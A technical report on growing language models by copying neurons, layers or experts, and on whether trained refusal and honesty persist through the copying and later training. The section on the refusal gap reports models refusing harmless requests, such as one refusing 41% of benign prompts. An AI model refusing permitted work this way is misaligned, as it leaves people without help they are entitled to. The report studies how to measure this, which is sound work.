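# Do refusal and honesty survive when a language model is grown by copying its parts?

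## What does it mean to grow a model by copying its parts?

Model growth means enlarging a trained neural network and continuing from its weights, instead of training the larger network from scratch. Developers usually grow large language models by inserting copies of trained components, then training the bigger model on more text. The copies start out identical or nearly identical to the originals and can diverge from them as training continues.

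*Expert Upcycling* (Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes growing a model this way at Amazon. The model started with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and had already trained on 380 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The team doubled the number of components called experts from 32 to 64 in the layers that had them, which brought the total to about 13 billion parameters. They then trained the enlarged model on another 190 billion tokens, or 380 billion in a longer run, and tested it on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, common sense and instruction following. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers honestly. The team had little reason to test for either, because they were growing the model during pre-training, before developers normally teach refusal.

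Suppose, though, that the starting model had been through that stage, and its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests, tested it and released it. Someone else then doubles its experts and trains it on a few hundred billion more tokens. This is plausible, since Dwivedi and colleagues consider their method particularly attractive for publicly available models, where somebody else has already paid for the first round of training. Under the rules in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which describes an industry safety benchmark, any change that affects the end-to-end workflow makes a different system, so the enlarged model would count as one. That doesn't settle whether the old test results still predict what the enlarged model will do.

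### Layers, experts and routers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector, so x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l), where x_l is the vector that enters layer l and f_l(x_l) is the change. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Copying works in large part because every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, so a copied layer receives input in a format it can already use.

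Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, using several parallel units called heads. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in a given layer, so every token uses all of the model's parameters.

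A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces that single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, the experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the K highest-scoring experts process it, a rule known as top-K routing. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the output as

MoE(x) = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the K selected experts,

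where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i(x) is the router's score for it. If four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and K is 2, the block's output is 0.5·E_1(x) + 0.3·E_2(x), and the other two experts do no work on that token. A model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses at any moment. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, has 685 billion parameters by NVIDIA's count and uses 37 billion per token.

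In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but has no settled policy about what to help with. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically fine-tune it on example responses, then adjust it further using comparisons between better and worse answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests, and it can produce a surprisingly narrow range of replies. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its replies began with the same few words.

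Growing a model can disrupt this order. A grown model normally needs continued pre-training, meaning further next-token training on general text, before it makes good use of its extra parameters. If the model was already safety-trained, this additional pre-training comes after safety training.

### Four ways to copy

The oldest method widens each layer by copying individual neurons or attention heads. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, trace it to Net2Net, a 2016 technique for image networks. Net2Net introduced the aim of function-preserving expansion, which means that the larger network should give exactly the same output as the smaller one on every input until training resumes. The same idea works inside a mixture of experts, where *SPARKLING* (2026) doubles the inner width of each expert without changing the number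 of experts.

Copying whole layers makes the model deeper. There are two common arrangements. Stacking places a second copy of the layers on top of the originals, so that layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Interposition puts each copy directly after its original, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found interposition better for models that had already trained for a long time. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which covers a model with 209 billion parameters, found no clear gain from interposition and used stacking.

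Sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward block into every expert. *EMO* (2026) writes the starting condition as E_1(x) = E_2(x) = … = FFN(x), where FFN is the original block. At that point the experts are interchangeable, and the new router has not learned which tokens to send where. The method takes its name from *Sparse Upcycling* (2022).

Expert upcycling, the method in the Amazon experiment, copies some or all of the experts in a model that is already a mixture of experts. Here the router has already been trained, and each copied expert also gets a copy of its original's routing weights. Dwivedi and colleagues kept K fixed, so the enlarged model does no more computation per token than before, whereas Wang and colleagues doubled K along with the number of experts. *InfiX-V1*'s developers copied only the busiest experts and raised K in separate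 steps.

Growing a model this way is meant to save computing time. In the Amazon experiment, a training step took about 2.2 seconds with 32 experts and 4.2 seconds with 64, so a run that spends its first two-thirds at the smaller size saves 2/3 × (4.2 − 2.2)/4.2, or about 32%. The team reports a similar saving, with 27,888 GPU hours for the grown model against 41,328 for a 64-expert model trained from scratch. The two models finished with nearly equal loss (the average error in predicting the next token), though the grown one trailed by 1.3 points on the benchmark average. The longer run narrowed that gap to 0.3 points (56.4 against 56.7), but it spent only half its training at the smaller size, which by the same arithmetic reduces the saving to about 24%. Wang and colleagues instead stress that laboratories accumulate smaller trained models as a by-product of their work, and that growing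 them recovers some of this "sunk cost".

It is harder to tell how widely developers use growth. Mallik and colleagues describe it as largely absent from production pipelines. They also found that its advantage is most reliable when the model only doubles in size, and shrinks as the training budget increases. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories practise and few document. His evidence about the leading laboratories is thin, since it rests partly on OpenAI's statement that it predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller runs, which a developer can do without growing a model. But he also lists several published models that were grown, and *InfiX-V1*, released in November 2026, went through four expansions. Developers do use growth at large scale, but nobody can say what share of current models were grown.

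### Refusal, honesty and the refusal gap

A disposition is a trained tendency in behaviour, as distinct from a skill or a piece of knowledge. Refusal is the tendency to decline harmful requests. Honesty is the tendency to assert what the model's own information supports and to admit when the model does not know. Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model that repeats a false date it learned in pre-training is wrong but not dishonest. The difference matters especially for grown models, because more parameters and more text usually bring more knowledge, and the higher scores on factual questions that result could easily be mistaken for greater honesty.

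Refusal looks simpler to measure, since one can send harmful requests and count refusals. That number is misleading by itself, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The remedy is to send harmless requests as well and subtract:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, call the same quantity the "harm gap". They tested models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 38 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one, a gap of 0.37. A model that refused 99 of each would have the highest refusal rate of the three but a gap of zero.

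Suppose a model refuses 92 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones before its experts are doubled. After the doubling and further training, it refuses 97 and 55. The gap between the two refusal rates has fallen from 0.82 to 0.42, so the model has become much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who counted only the harmful prompts would report that safety had improved.

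Surveys of existing models suggest that this is a practical problem, though none of them focused on growth. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating risky requests from benign ones but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The paper measured this separation with Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing that is the same subtraction. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content. One of them, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of toxic ones.

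The gap has weaknesses of its own. Rates of 0.92 and 0.10 give the same gap as 0.82 and 0, so it is best to report both rates with it. It also treats refusal as all or nothing, while Weidener and colleagues found that half of the frontier models they examined often hedged on the riskiest prompts and then helped anyway. With 100 prompts of each kind, the sampling error on Llama's 0.82 is roughly plus or minus 0.08, so a drop of a few hundredths after growth would not show that refusal had changed.

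### Copying, further training and the order of events

"Does safety training survive growth?" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Copying can itself change a model's behaviour, before any further training. A function-preserving expansion by definition leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so refusal and honesty stay exactly as they were. Not every expansion is function-preserving. In the Amazon experiment, loss on the new training text rose from 1.32 to 1.38 immediately after the experts were doubled. That increase is small, given that a model with randomly initialized weights would have started at 10.5. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could stay almost flat even if behaviour on a few hundred harmful prompts changed a good deal. Only a refusal test on the freshly copied model would show whether copying had changed how it responds to such prompts.

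The training that follows growth can weaken refusal by itself. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues safety-trained Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on benign data, without copying any part of it. The share of harmful answers to a standard set of harmful prompts rose from 18% to 73%. With the team's own method, designed to make safety training last, it still rose from 11% to 70%. Fine-tuning is not the same as continued pre-training, so these figures do not transfer directly to grown models. But without a comparison to a model that was trained further and not grown, a fall in refusal after growth and further training is not evidence that copying caused it.

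Isolating the effect of growth requires an ungrown twin, which is the original model trained at its original size on the same additional text. Dwivedi and colleagues included such a twin when they measured loss, and the same design would work for refusal. Suppose the gap is 0.82 at the start, 0.80 just after copying, and 0.50 once the grown model has finished training, while the ungrown twin ends at 0.55. The grown model's gap has fallen by 0.32, but growth accounts for only about 0.05 of that, which is within the sampling error of a 100-prompt test. Without the twin, the whole drop would seem to come from growth.

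Finally, the order of growth and safety training matters. *InfiX-V1* went through all four of its expansions during pre-training and was post-trained afterwards. A model built in that order has no trained refusal to lose when its parts are copied, so a good refusal score at the end measures how well post-training works on a grown network, not whether a disposition can persist through growth. In the opening case, safety training comes first. A developer might also safety-train a model, grow it, and safety-train it again before release. The finished model could then refuse reliably whether the original training had survived or the second round had replaced it, and only a test between growth and the second round could distinguish the two.

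## Does the enlarged model behave the same before any further training?

Some ways of copying a model's parts provably leave every output unchanged, while others shift the outputs a little on ordinary text. None of the growth papers discussed below reports a refusal test on a freshly copied model, so the evidence for those methods is limited to algebra, loss figures and capability benchmarks.

### Copying that changes nothing

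A language model gives a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. So if the enlarged model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original on every input, it also gives the same probability to every possible reply, including every refusal and every lie. With the same system prompt and sampling settings, its refusal rate on any set of prompts is therefore the same as the original's, regardless of how refusal works inside the model.

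Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to achieve this for single neurons. A neuron reads the input through its incoming weights, computes an activation h, and passes on w·h, where w is its outgoing weight. A copy with the same incoming weights computes the same h. Halving the outgoing weight of both then gives

(w/2)·h + (w/2)·h = w·h.

A neuron with activation 0.5 and outgoing weight 6 contributes 3. After copying, the two neurons each have outgoing weight 3 and contribute 1.5, so the total is still 3. In general, if a neuron with outgoing weight w becomes c identical neurons, each gets weight w/c. Chen and colleagues picked neurons to copy at random with replacement, so the number of copies, and therefore the divisor, varied between neurons. Many current feed-forward blocks compute each activation by multiplying two values, each calculated from the input with its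 own set of weights. Dividing the outgoing weights works there too, provided the copy duplicates both sets of incoming weights.

Attention heads need slightly more care, as Mallik and colleagues explain. A head scores each earlier token, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. The head then mixes information from the tokens in those proportions, and an output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. To copy a head exactly, one duplicates the parameters that produce the scores and the information, and halves only the output matrix. Halving the scores would change how much the head attends to each token. Scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 1 and 0 give 0.73 and 0.27.

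Widening the residual stream itself is harder because transformer layers normalize the vector they read, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. The vector (3, 1) has a mean square of 5. Copying both coordinates gives (3, 1, 3, 1), which has the same mean square, but copying only the first gives (3, 1, 3), which has a mean square of 6.33, so every later layer reads a rescaled input. This is probably why HyperCloning, a function-preserving method for transformers that Mallik and colleagues tested, is exact only if the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. When they widened a model from 512 coordinates to 1,280, it matched the original only approximately.

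Adding a layer that does nothing is easier in a transformer than it was in older networks. Each transformer layer only adds a change to the residual stream, so a new layer whose final weights are all zero leaves the stream unchanged. In older networks, Chen and colleagues had to insert a layer that reproduced its input. This works when the activation function only sets negative numbers to zero, because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it fails with some other common activation functions.

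Berenz (2026), in *Successive Capacity Growth*, tested the zero-output method. He added transformer blocks whose attention and feed-forward outputs both started at zero, as well as new attention heads with copied inputs and zeroed outputs. These additions changed the network's outputs by exactly 0.0. The network was a small vision encoder that started with 283,000 parameters, but the same algebra applies to language models.

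The last exact case is sparse upcycling, where every expert starts as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward block. If the routing weights of the selected experts add up to one, then

Σ p_i · FFN(x) = FFN(x) · Σ p_i = FFN(x).

It makes no difference which experts the router selects, or that nobody has trained the router yet, because every expert gives the same answer.

The copy is exact only if the routing weights add up to one, which depends on when the router applies softmax. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) compares two options. If the router selects the K highest-scoring experts and then applies softmax to their scores, the weights add up to one. If it applies softmax to all the scores and then discards those outside the top K, the remaining weights add up to less than one. With eight experts, top-2 routing and an untrained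 router that scores all experts about equally, each selected expert gets a weight of about 1/8, and the block's output shrinks to about a quarter of its proper size.

He and colleagues nevertheless found that the second order trained better, so they kept it and enlarged the experts' weights to compensate. In the type of block they analysed, multiplying both weight matrices by s multiplies the output by s³, so here each matrix is multiplied by the cube root of 4, about 1.59. This restores the output's typical size but not its exact size for every token, because the router's weights for a given token are only approximately 1/8.

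### Why developers give up exactness

Developers often depart from exact copying on purpose. Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to copied neurons unless the training method already includes randomness that would make them diverge. They acknowledge that with this noise, the larger network only approximates the original.

Mallik and colleagues prefer a method that multiplies all the inherited weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds noise throughout. In language models of up to 610 million parameters, it beat Net2Net, even though Net2Net starts closer to the original model. The grown models in their comparison returned to the original's loss within a few training steps.

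That is a good trade for someone growing a base model, but it would be riskier for a safety-trained one. General text repairs the loss, but an assistant rarely refuses anything in it, so there is no particular reason to expect it to repair refusal too. This is an inference, since Mallik and colleagues didn't grow safety-trained models.

In expert upcycling, by contrast, there is some evidence that a model ends up better if it closely matches the original at the start. Across 65 runs, Dwivedi and colleagues found that models with lower loss immediately after copying also tended to have lower loss at the end of training (a rank correlation of 0.80 on validation loss). Most of their attempts to make the copied experts differ from the start did slightly worse than plain copying. So whether a developer has a commercial reason to preserve the model's behaviour seems to depend on how the model is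 grown.

### Splitting a dense block into smaller experts

Many recent mixtures of experts use a large number of small experts. A developer can build one from a dense model by slicing the feed-forward block into groups of neurons, called shards, and copying each shard several times. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a block cut into two shards satisfies FFN(x) = S_1(x) + S_2(x).

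The experts are no longer interchangeable, because each token needs one copy of every shard. Suppose there are two shards, two copies of each, and top-2 routing. A router that picks two of the four experts at random will pick two copies of the same shard a third of the time, leaving half of the original neurons unused for that token. With eight shards, eight copies of each, and top-8 routing, only about 0.4% of the possible selections contain one copy of each shard. When He and colleagues tried this naive version, its loss started very high and never fell back to the dense model's.

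Their solution is virtual group initialization. It gives the first copy of every shard the same router weights, the second copy of every shard another common set of weights, and so on. In their example the four experts score 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two experts with 0.3 are copies of different shards. Top-2 routing therefore always selects one copy of S_1 and one of S_2. Both have the same weight, so the block computes

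0.3·S_1(x) + 0.3·S_2(x) = 0.3·FFN(x),

which is the original output at the wrong scale. Enlarging the experts' weights then corrects the scale, exactly if the routing weights are the same for every token and approximately if they vary. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists both virtual groups and weight scaling as features of the company's current training library.

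### Copying experts that already exist

Expert upcycling starts from a model whose experts already differ, and copying them directly can change the model's output. The following example, derived for this report from the routing rule, shows how.

Suppose a top-2 router gives experts A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It selects A and B and rescales their weights to add up to one, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If each expert is then copied along with its row of router weights, the softmax divides the total among six experts, so each copy of A gets 0.3, each copy of B gets 0.15 and each copy of C gets 0.05. The router now selects the two copies of A.

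| | Experts selected | Output of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | A and B | 2/3·E_A(x) + 1/3·E_B(x) |
| After copying, top-2 | A and its copy | E_A(x) |
| After copying, top-4 | A, B and their copies | 2/3·E_A(x) + 1/3·E_B(x) |

The router no longer selects B, although B is still in the model, unchanged. The output has changed by 1/3·(E_A(x) − E_B(x)), which is small where A and B give similar outputs and larger where they differ. With top-8 routing, copying every expert once fills the eight slots with the four highest-scoring originals and their copies, so the other four originals drop out. With top-1 routing, the output stays the same provided the selected expert's weight is still one, since either copy of A gives the same output.

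The bottom row of the table shows the result of doubling K as well. Wang and colleagues do this and point out that copying the experts and the router together then leaves the output unchanged. Their router scores each expert independently instead of using softmax, so this is strictly true only if the selected scores are also rescaled. Otherwise the output would double. In practice they add a little noise to the new experts, which they report has a negligible effect on the output. Doubling K also increases computation. Their 3-billion-parameter model went from using about 703 million parameters per token to 892 million.

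Dwivedi and colleagues, who keep K fixed, describe exact preservation as "structurally unavailable" for mixtures of experts because routing is all-or-nothing, so even a tiny change in the scores can change which experts run. This is a fair description of their own method but too strong as a general claim. Doubling K preserves behavior exactly, and so does a construction in their own appendix, in which the router can never select the new experts. That construction is useless in practice because experts that never run receive no training signal, and the paper uses it only as a step in a proof. Letting each token use at most one copy of any original expert would also be exact, with K unchanged, by the same arithmetic as above, but it isn't among the router variants they tested.

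### The expert upcycling operator

Dwivedi and colleagues define their copying procedure precisely enough to see which tokens it is likely to affect. It takes a model with E experts in each mixture layer and produces one with mE, in two steps:

1. Give each expert e a replication count r_e of at least 1, so that the counts add up to mE, and make the enlarged layer contain r_e identical versions of that expert. Uniform copying sets every r_e to m.
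2. Give each version the original's router weights, then add a small random number between −δ and δ to the router bias (a constant added to an expert's score) of each new copy. The originals keep their biases.

Everything else, including the attention blocks, stays the same. The noise in step 2 is meant to help the copies diverge once training resumes. It does little to fix the problem in the example, because a copy of A will still outrank B unless their scores were already almost equal.

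In the run that grew a model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, the team copied some experts more than others. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each expert's weights, g_e, and gave extra copies to the experts with the largest ‖g_e‖², so one expert could receive several and another none. The reasoning is that changing an expert's weights by a small fixed amount can change the loss by at most about ‖g_e‖ times that amount, so further training has the most to gain where the gradient is large. In a smaller test with a short training run, this rule closed 26.5% of the gap in loss between the small model and a large one trained from scratch, compared with 8.2% for uniform copying.

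The rule has an awkward implication for safety training, though it is only derived from the procedure. If only some experts are copied, the tokens at risk under top-2 routing are those whose highest-scoring expert has been copied. In the example, if A is copied but B isn't, the two versions of A still take both slots and B is left out. If B is copied but A isn't, the router selects A and one version of B, and the output stays the same.

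An expert might matter mainly for whether the model refuses a request. The team computes gradients from general training text, where refusals are rare, so such an expert would probably have a small gradient and get no extra copies. Wherever it ranked second behind an expert that had been copied, a copy of that expert would take its place. Testing would be needed to show whether any model has such an expert.

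In their largest run, Dwivedi and colleagues found that loss rose from 1.32 to 1.38 immediately after copying. This means the enlarged model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability, taking a geometric average. Elsewhere the paper says the gap in loss is below 0.01 in practice. That may be true of its smaller experiments, but the paper doesn't explain why the gap in the largest run is bigger.

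Even 0.06 is modest, considering that copying can remove an active expert from a large share of tokens. It probably helps that only half of the model's layers contain experts, that the second-ranked expert always has less than half of the weight, and that the residual stream carries forward everything the earlier layers computed, whatever happens in one block.

### Copying whole layers

A copied layer is not a zero-output layer, since it goes on doing its original job. Placing a copy directly after the original turns x + f(x) into

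x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)).

If each layer changes the residual stream only slightly, a layer and its copy make nearly the same change, so together they contribute about twice what the single layer did.

Wang and colleagues tested language models immediately after growth, before any further training. Adding experts caused only a minor drop in accuracy on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and sometimes a slight improvement, which they attributed to randomness in the evaluation. Adding layers caused a larger but not severe drop. The benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and none involves a harmful request.

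They credit this tolerance to pre-norm, which most current transformers use. A pre-norm layer reads a normalized copy of the vector h and adds its change to the original, giving h + F(LN(h)), where LN is the normalization. The older post-norm arrangement normalizes the sum, giving LN(h + F(h)). A duplicated pre-norm layer therefore leaves the incoming vector intact and adds another change to it, while a duplicated post-norm layer rescales everything accumulated so far, so the effects of copying spread further.

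A rough calculation suggests why pre-norm models keep working even when every layer appears twice. Let x_0 be the vector that enters the first layer and Σf the sum of what the layers add to it. If each layer's contribution roughly doubles, the final vector changes from x_0 + Σf to about x_0 + 2Σf. The model normalizes this vector before it predicts a token, which removes its length and keeps its direction. For example, if x_0 is (1, 0) and Σf is (0, 10), doubling Σf changes the final vector from (1, 10) to (1, 20), which is about twice as long but points less than three degrees away. This calculation was made for this report and is idealized, because in a real model each layer's output depends on what earlier layers added. It also applies only to interposition, where each copy sits beside its original.

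Stacking disrupts the model more, because the copy of the first layer takes the last layer's output as its input. Wang and colleagues found that the average size of the expert weights in their 3-billion-parameter model rises from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last. Stacking makes it fall back to 0.0323 halfway up the enlarged model, a drop about ten times as large as the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Plain stacking is nonetheless common in research. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, for example, Liew and Kato (2025) widened their models with a function-preserving method but deepened them by copying layers directly.

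A developer could avoid the disruption from copying layers by setting the output weights of each copied layer to zero. The deeper model would then match the original exactly, for the same reason that it does with Berenz's blocks.

### Why a small rise in loss can't certify safety

A small change in average loss can hide a large change in refusal, and a rough calculation shows how large.

Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 calls for a refusal, and that the loss on those documents rises by 5 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. That is a collapse. It divides the probability of the correct token by e⁵, or about 148, so a refusal that the model would have begun with probability 0.9 now has a probability of 0.006. If nothing else changes and the documents are of similar length, the average loss rises by

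5 × 1/10,000 = 0.0005.

This is a twentieth of the 0.01 that Dwivedi and colleagues regard as negligible, and less than a hundredth of the 0.06 in their largest run. The example also errs on the high side, because it assumes that every token in those documents gets worse. Refusals tend to open with a few stock words, and a model that has lost them may go on to help. If only 5 tokens in a 500-token document get worse, the average changes by just 0.000005.

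An average rise in loss of ε is compatible with a rise of ε/p on a fraction p of the data. For ε = 0.01 and p = 1/10,000, that is 100 nats, so the average rules out almost no change on that fraction. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, and a benchmark without harmful requests doesn't measure the model's behavior on them at all.

This doesn't mean that copying probably destroys refusal. Copying doesn't target refusal, and if it disturbs all of the model's behaviour about equally, a rise of 0.06 suggests mild damage everywhere. But that assumes refusal is about as sturdy as the model's other behaviour, which is what needs to be tested.

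Measuring the refusal gap before and immediately after copying takes little compute. Comparing the probabilities that the original and enlarged models give to the opening words of a refusal is also useful, because a count of refusals can miss a change. If that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.7, a model that always picks its most likely token will still refuse every time. A function-preserving expansion should leave these probabilities unchanged up to rounding error, and if they differ by more than that, there is a mistake in the copying code.

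## What makes the copies diverge, and how far do they go?

A function-preserving expansion leaves refusal unchanged until training resumes. After that, a copy can diverge from its original only if the two receive different updates. Researchers call the initial source of that difference symmetry breaking. Copied neurons and experts run in parallel and can receive the same input, so they may never diverge unless something breaks the symmetry. Copied layers diverge on their own because they run in sequence and receive different inputs.

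### Neurons side by side

Take two neurons that read the same input x, with incoming weights w_1 and w_2 and outgoing weights a_1 and a_2. Together they compute

f(x) = a_1·s(w_1·x) + a_2·s(w_2·x),

where s is the activation function. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight changes. For neuron i, the gradients are

∂L/∂a_i = L′(f)·s(w_i·x)

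∂L/∂w_i = L′(f)·a_i·s′(w_i·x)·x.

The factor L′(f) depends only on the combined output, so it is the same for both neurons. If a_1 = a_2 and w_1 = w_2, the rest of the right-hand side is the same too. Both neurons then get the same update and are still equal at the next step, where the same argument applies. The pair therefore remains equivalent to a single neuron however long training lasts.

Random sampling of the training text doesn't make the copies diverge. Developers compute gradients on small random batches (minibatches), which makes every update noisy, but both copies of a neuron process the same batch and get the same noise. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also gives identical neurons identical updates, provided its running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient start out equal for both neurons.

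Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly lets the copies diverge without changing the model's output at the time of copying. If the original weight was 6, outgoing weights of 4 and 2 give the same output as 3 and 3, but w_1 now has twice the gradient of w_2. Adam weakens this effect because it divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which cancels a constant factor of two. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also lets the copies diverge, since one can be off while the other is updated.

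A tiny difference between the neurons may or may not grow. Let w_1 = w + u, w_2 = w − u, a_1 = a + b and a_2 = a − b, with u and b very small. If the activation function is a straight line wherever the neuron is active, gradient descent in small steps gives

du/dt = q·b and db/dt = q·u,

where q is the average of −L′(f)·s′(w·x)·x over the training data. Some combination of u and b therefore grows in proportion to e^(|q|t). But q also drives the learning of w itself, since dw/dt = q·a. While the original neuron still has something to learn, small differences grow. Once it has finished learning, q averages about zero and they stay small. This is a derivation for one pair of neurons, not a measurement, but it suggests that copies of a thoroughly trained component should separate slowly.

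### Layers in series

When a copied layer follows its original, the original receives x and the copy receives x + f(x). A neuron that is active only when a certain coordinate is positive can therefore be inactive in the first layer and active in the second, for example if that coordinate is −0.5 and the first layer raises it by 1. On that token, only the second layer's version of the neuron gets an update. The second layer also alters the loss gradient that passes through it to the first.

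In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grew language models from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, and finally ran a block of four middle layers twice on every token, using the same weights both times. This puts identical weights at two depths, much as copying does at the moment of growth. In a finished model with 370 million parameters, the gradients from the two passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.586. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the two passes were pushing the same weights in related but clearly different directions.

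When Liang and colleagues copied layers, they also copied Adam's running averages, so each copy started with the same momentum. This can't have kept the copies similar for long. At the team's settings, gradients from before the copying make up less than 1% of one average after about 45 steps and of the other after about 90, and training continued for more than 36,000 steps after the last round of copying. By the end, layers copied from the same source in that round had an average cosine similarity of 0.383, compared with 0.024 for other pairs of layers.

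So copied layers can lose most of their resemblance within about 29 billion tokens. But the last round of copying came less than a quarter of the way through pre-training, when the layers still had much to learn. Copies of a finished, safety-trained model would probably diverge more slowly.

### How experts separate

Experts also sit side by side, but a router can send them different tokens. Two copies that process different tokens get different gradients, so the randomness of the training text can make them diverge.

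The router doesn't always separate an expert from its copy. If a developer doubles K along with the number of experts, each expert and its copy run on the same tokens with equal weight so, like two equal neurons, they never diverge. The exact version of this method therefore needs added noise, which is presumably why Wang and colleagues, who use it, perturb the new experts slightly. With top-1 routing, each token goes to only one copy, so the two can diverge from the first step.

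Dwivedi and colleagues keep K fixed and describe three mechanisms that work together to make the copies diverge. The first is the noise their copying procedure adds to the router's biases. If another expert's score falls between those of two copies, the router may select only the higher-scoring copy.

Load balancing then keeps both copies in use. During training, the team adjusts the biases to spread tokens more evenly among the experts. Without this, a copy with a slightly lower score might rarely run, and an expert that doesn't run gets no updates.

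The third mechanism is feedback between routing and specialization. Suppose the router selects two experts and gives them weights p and 1 − p, so that the block's output is y = p·E_1(x) + (1 − p)·E_2(x). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then

∂L/∂p = g·(E_1(x) − E_2(x)).

While the experts are identical, training doesn't push the router to favour either one. Once chance has sent more code to one expert, that expert becomes slightly better at code. The gradient then raises the router's weight on that expert for code, so the expert gets more code to learn from. This feedback starts at zero and strengthens as the experts diverge.

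Load balancing doesn't guarantee that the copies will diverge. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) turned a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model into a mixture of eight experts per layer. With plain copying and load balancing across the whole model, the router always selected the same two experts and used most of the others little or not at all. Balancing each layer separately reduced the imbalance but made no significant difference to the model's loss or benchmark performance, which suggests that using every copy isn't enough to make them learn different things.

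### What longer training achieves

To measure how much a grown model benefits from its new experts, Dwivedi and colleagues compare it with a small model that never grew and a large model trained from scratch, all on the same total number of tokens:

gap closure = (L_small − L_grown) / (L_small − L_large).

They tested this on a model with about 1 billion parameters, which they pre-trained for 50,000 steps before increasing its experts from 32 to 64. After 5,000 further steps, the three losses were 2.850, 2.833 and 2.801, so the grown model had closed 0.017 of the 0.049 gap, or 34.7%. It had closed 64.0% after 13,000 steps, 84.3% after 25,000 and 98.0% after 51,000.

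This is indirect evidence that the copies diverged. If every copy had stayed identical to its original, the 64-expert model would have had little advantage over the 32-expert one. In the team's largest run, the grown model's training loss fell below the ungrown model's within 22 billion tokens. The losses show that the copies came to do usefully different work, but they don't show how different the copies became, and the team didn't report how similar the trained copies were.

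Adding noise to make the copies diverge faster made almost no difference. In the smaller model, plain copying ended at a loss of 2.76858. The best run with noise in the copied experts ended at 2.76859, and the best with noise in the router ended at 2.76819. The router noise improved the loss by 0.0004, which is less than 1% of the gap between the small and large models. Forcing the copies apart by making their weights perpendicular to the original's raised the final loss to 2.77487, an increase equal to about 12% of that gap. Completely random new experts ended at 2.963, worse than the 2.809 of the model that never grew.

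These results fit the rank correlation of 0.80 between initial and final loss. Changes that disrupt the model at the start hurt it more than the added diversity helps. But this finding is about loss on general text, and none of the team's 11 benchmarks tests safety, so it doesn't show whether a copy starting close to the original keeps its refusals.

Copies of experts that already differ also seem easier to put to use than many copies of a single block. In another comparison, with top-1 routing, Dwivedi and colleagues built models with 32 experts per mixture layer in two ways. Doubling 16 trained experts gave a final loss of 2.808, while making 32 copies of a dense model's block gave 3.049. They attribute the difference to how much more capacity the dense model has to gain. Another possible reason is that 32 identical experts with an untrained router must change much more before they specialize.

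### How similar do trained copies remain?

Experts can stay very close to the block they were copied from. *DeRS* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined a vision-language model built from the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, with four copied experts in every other layer. After fine-tuning, each expert's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original block, and the experts were equally similar to one another. For two sets of weights of equal overall size, a similarity of 0.999 means they differ by about 4.5% of that size.

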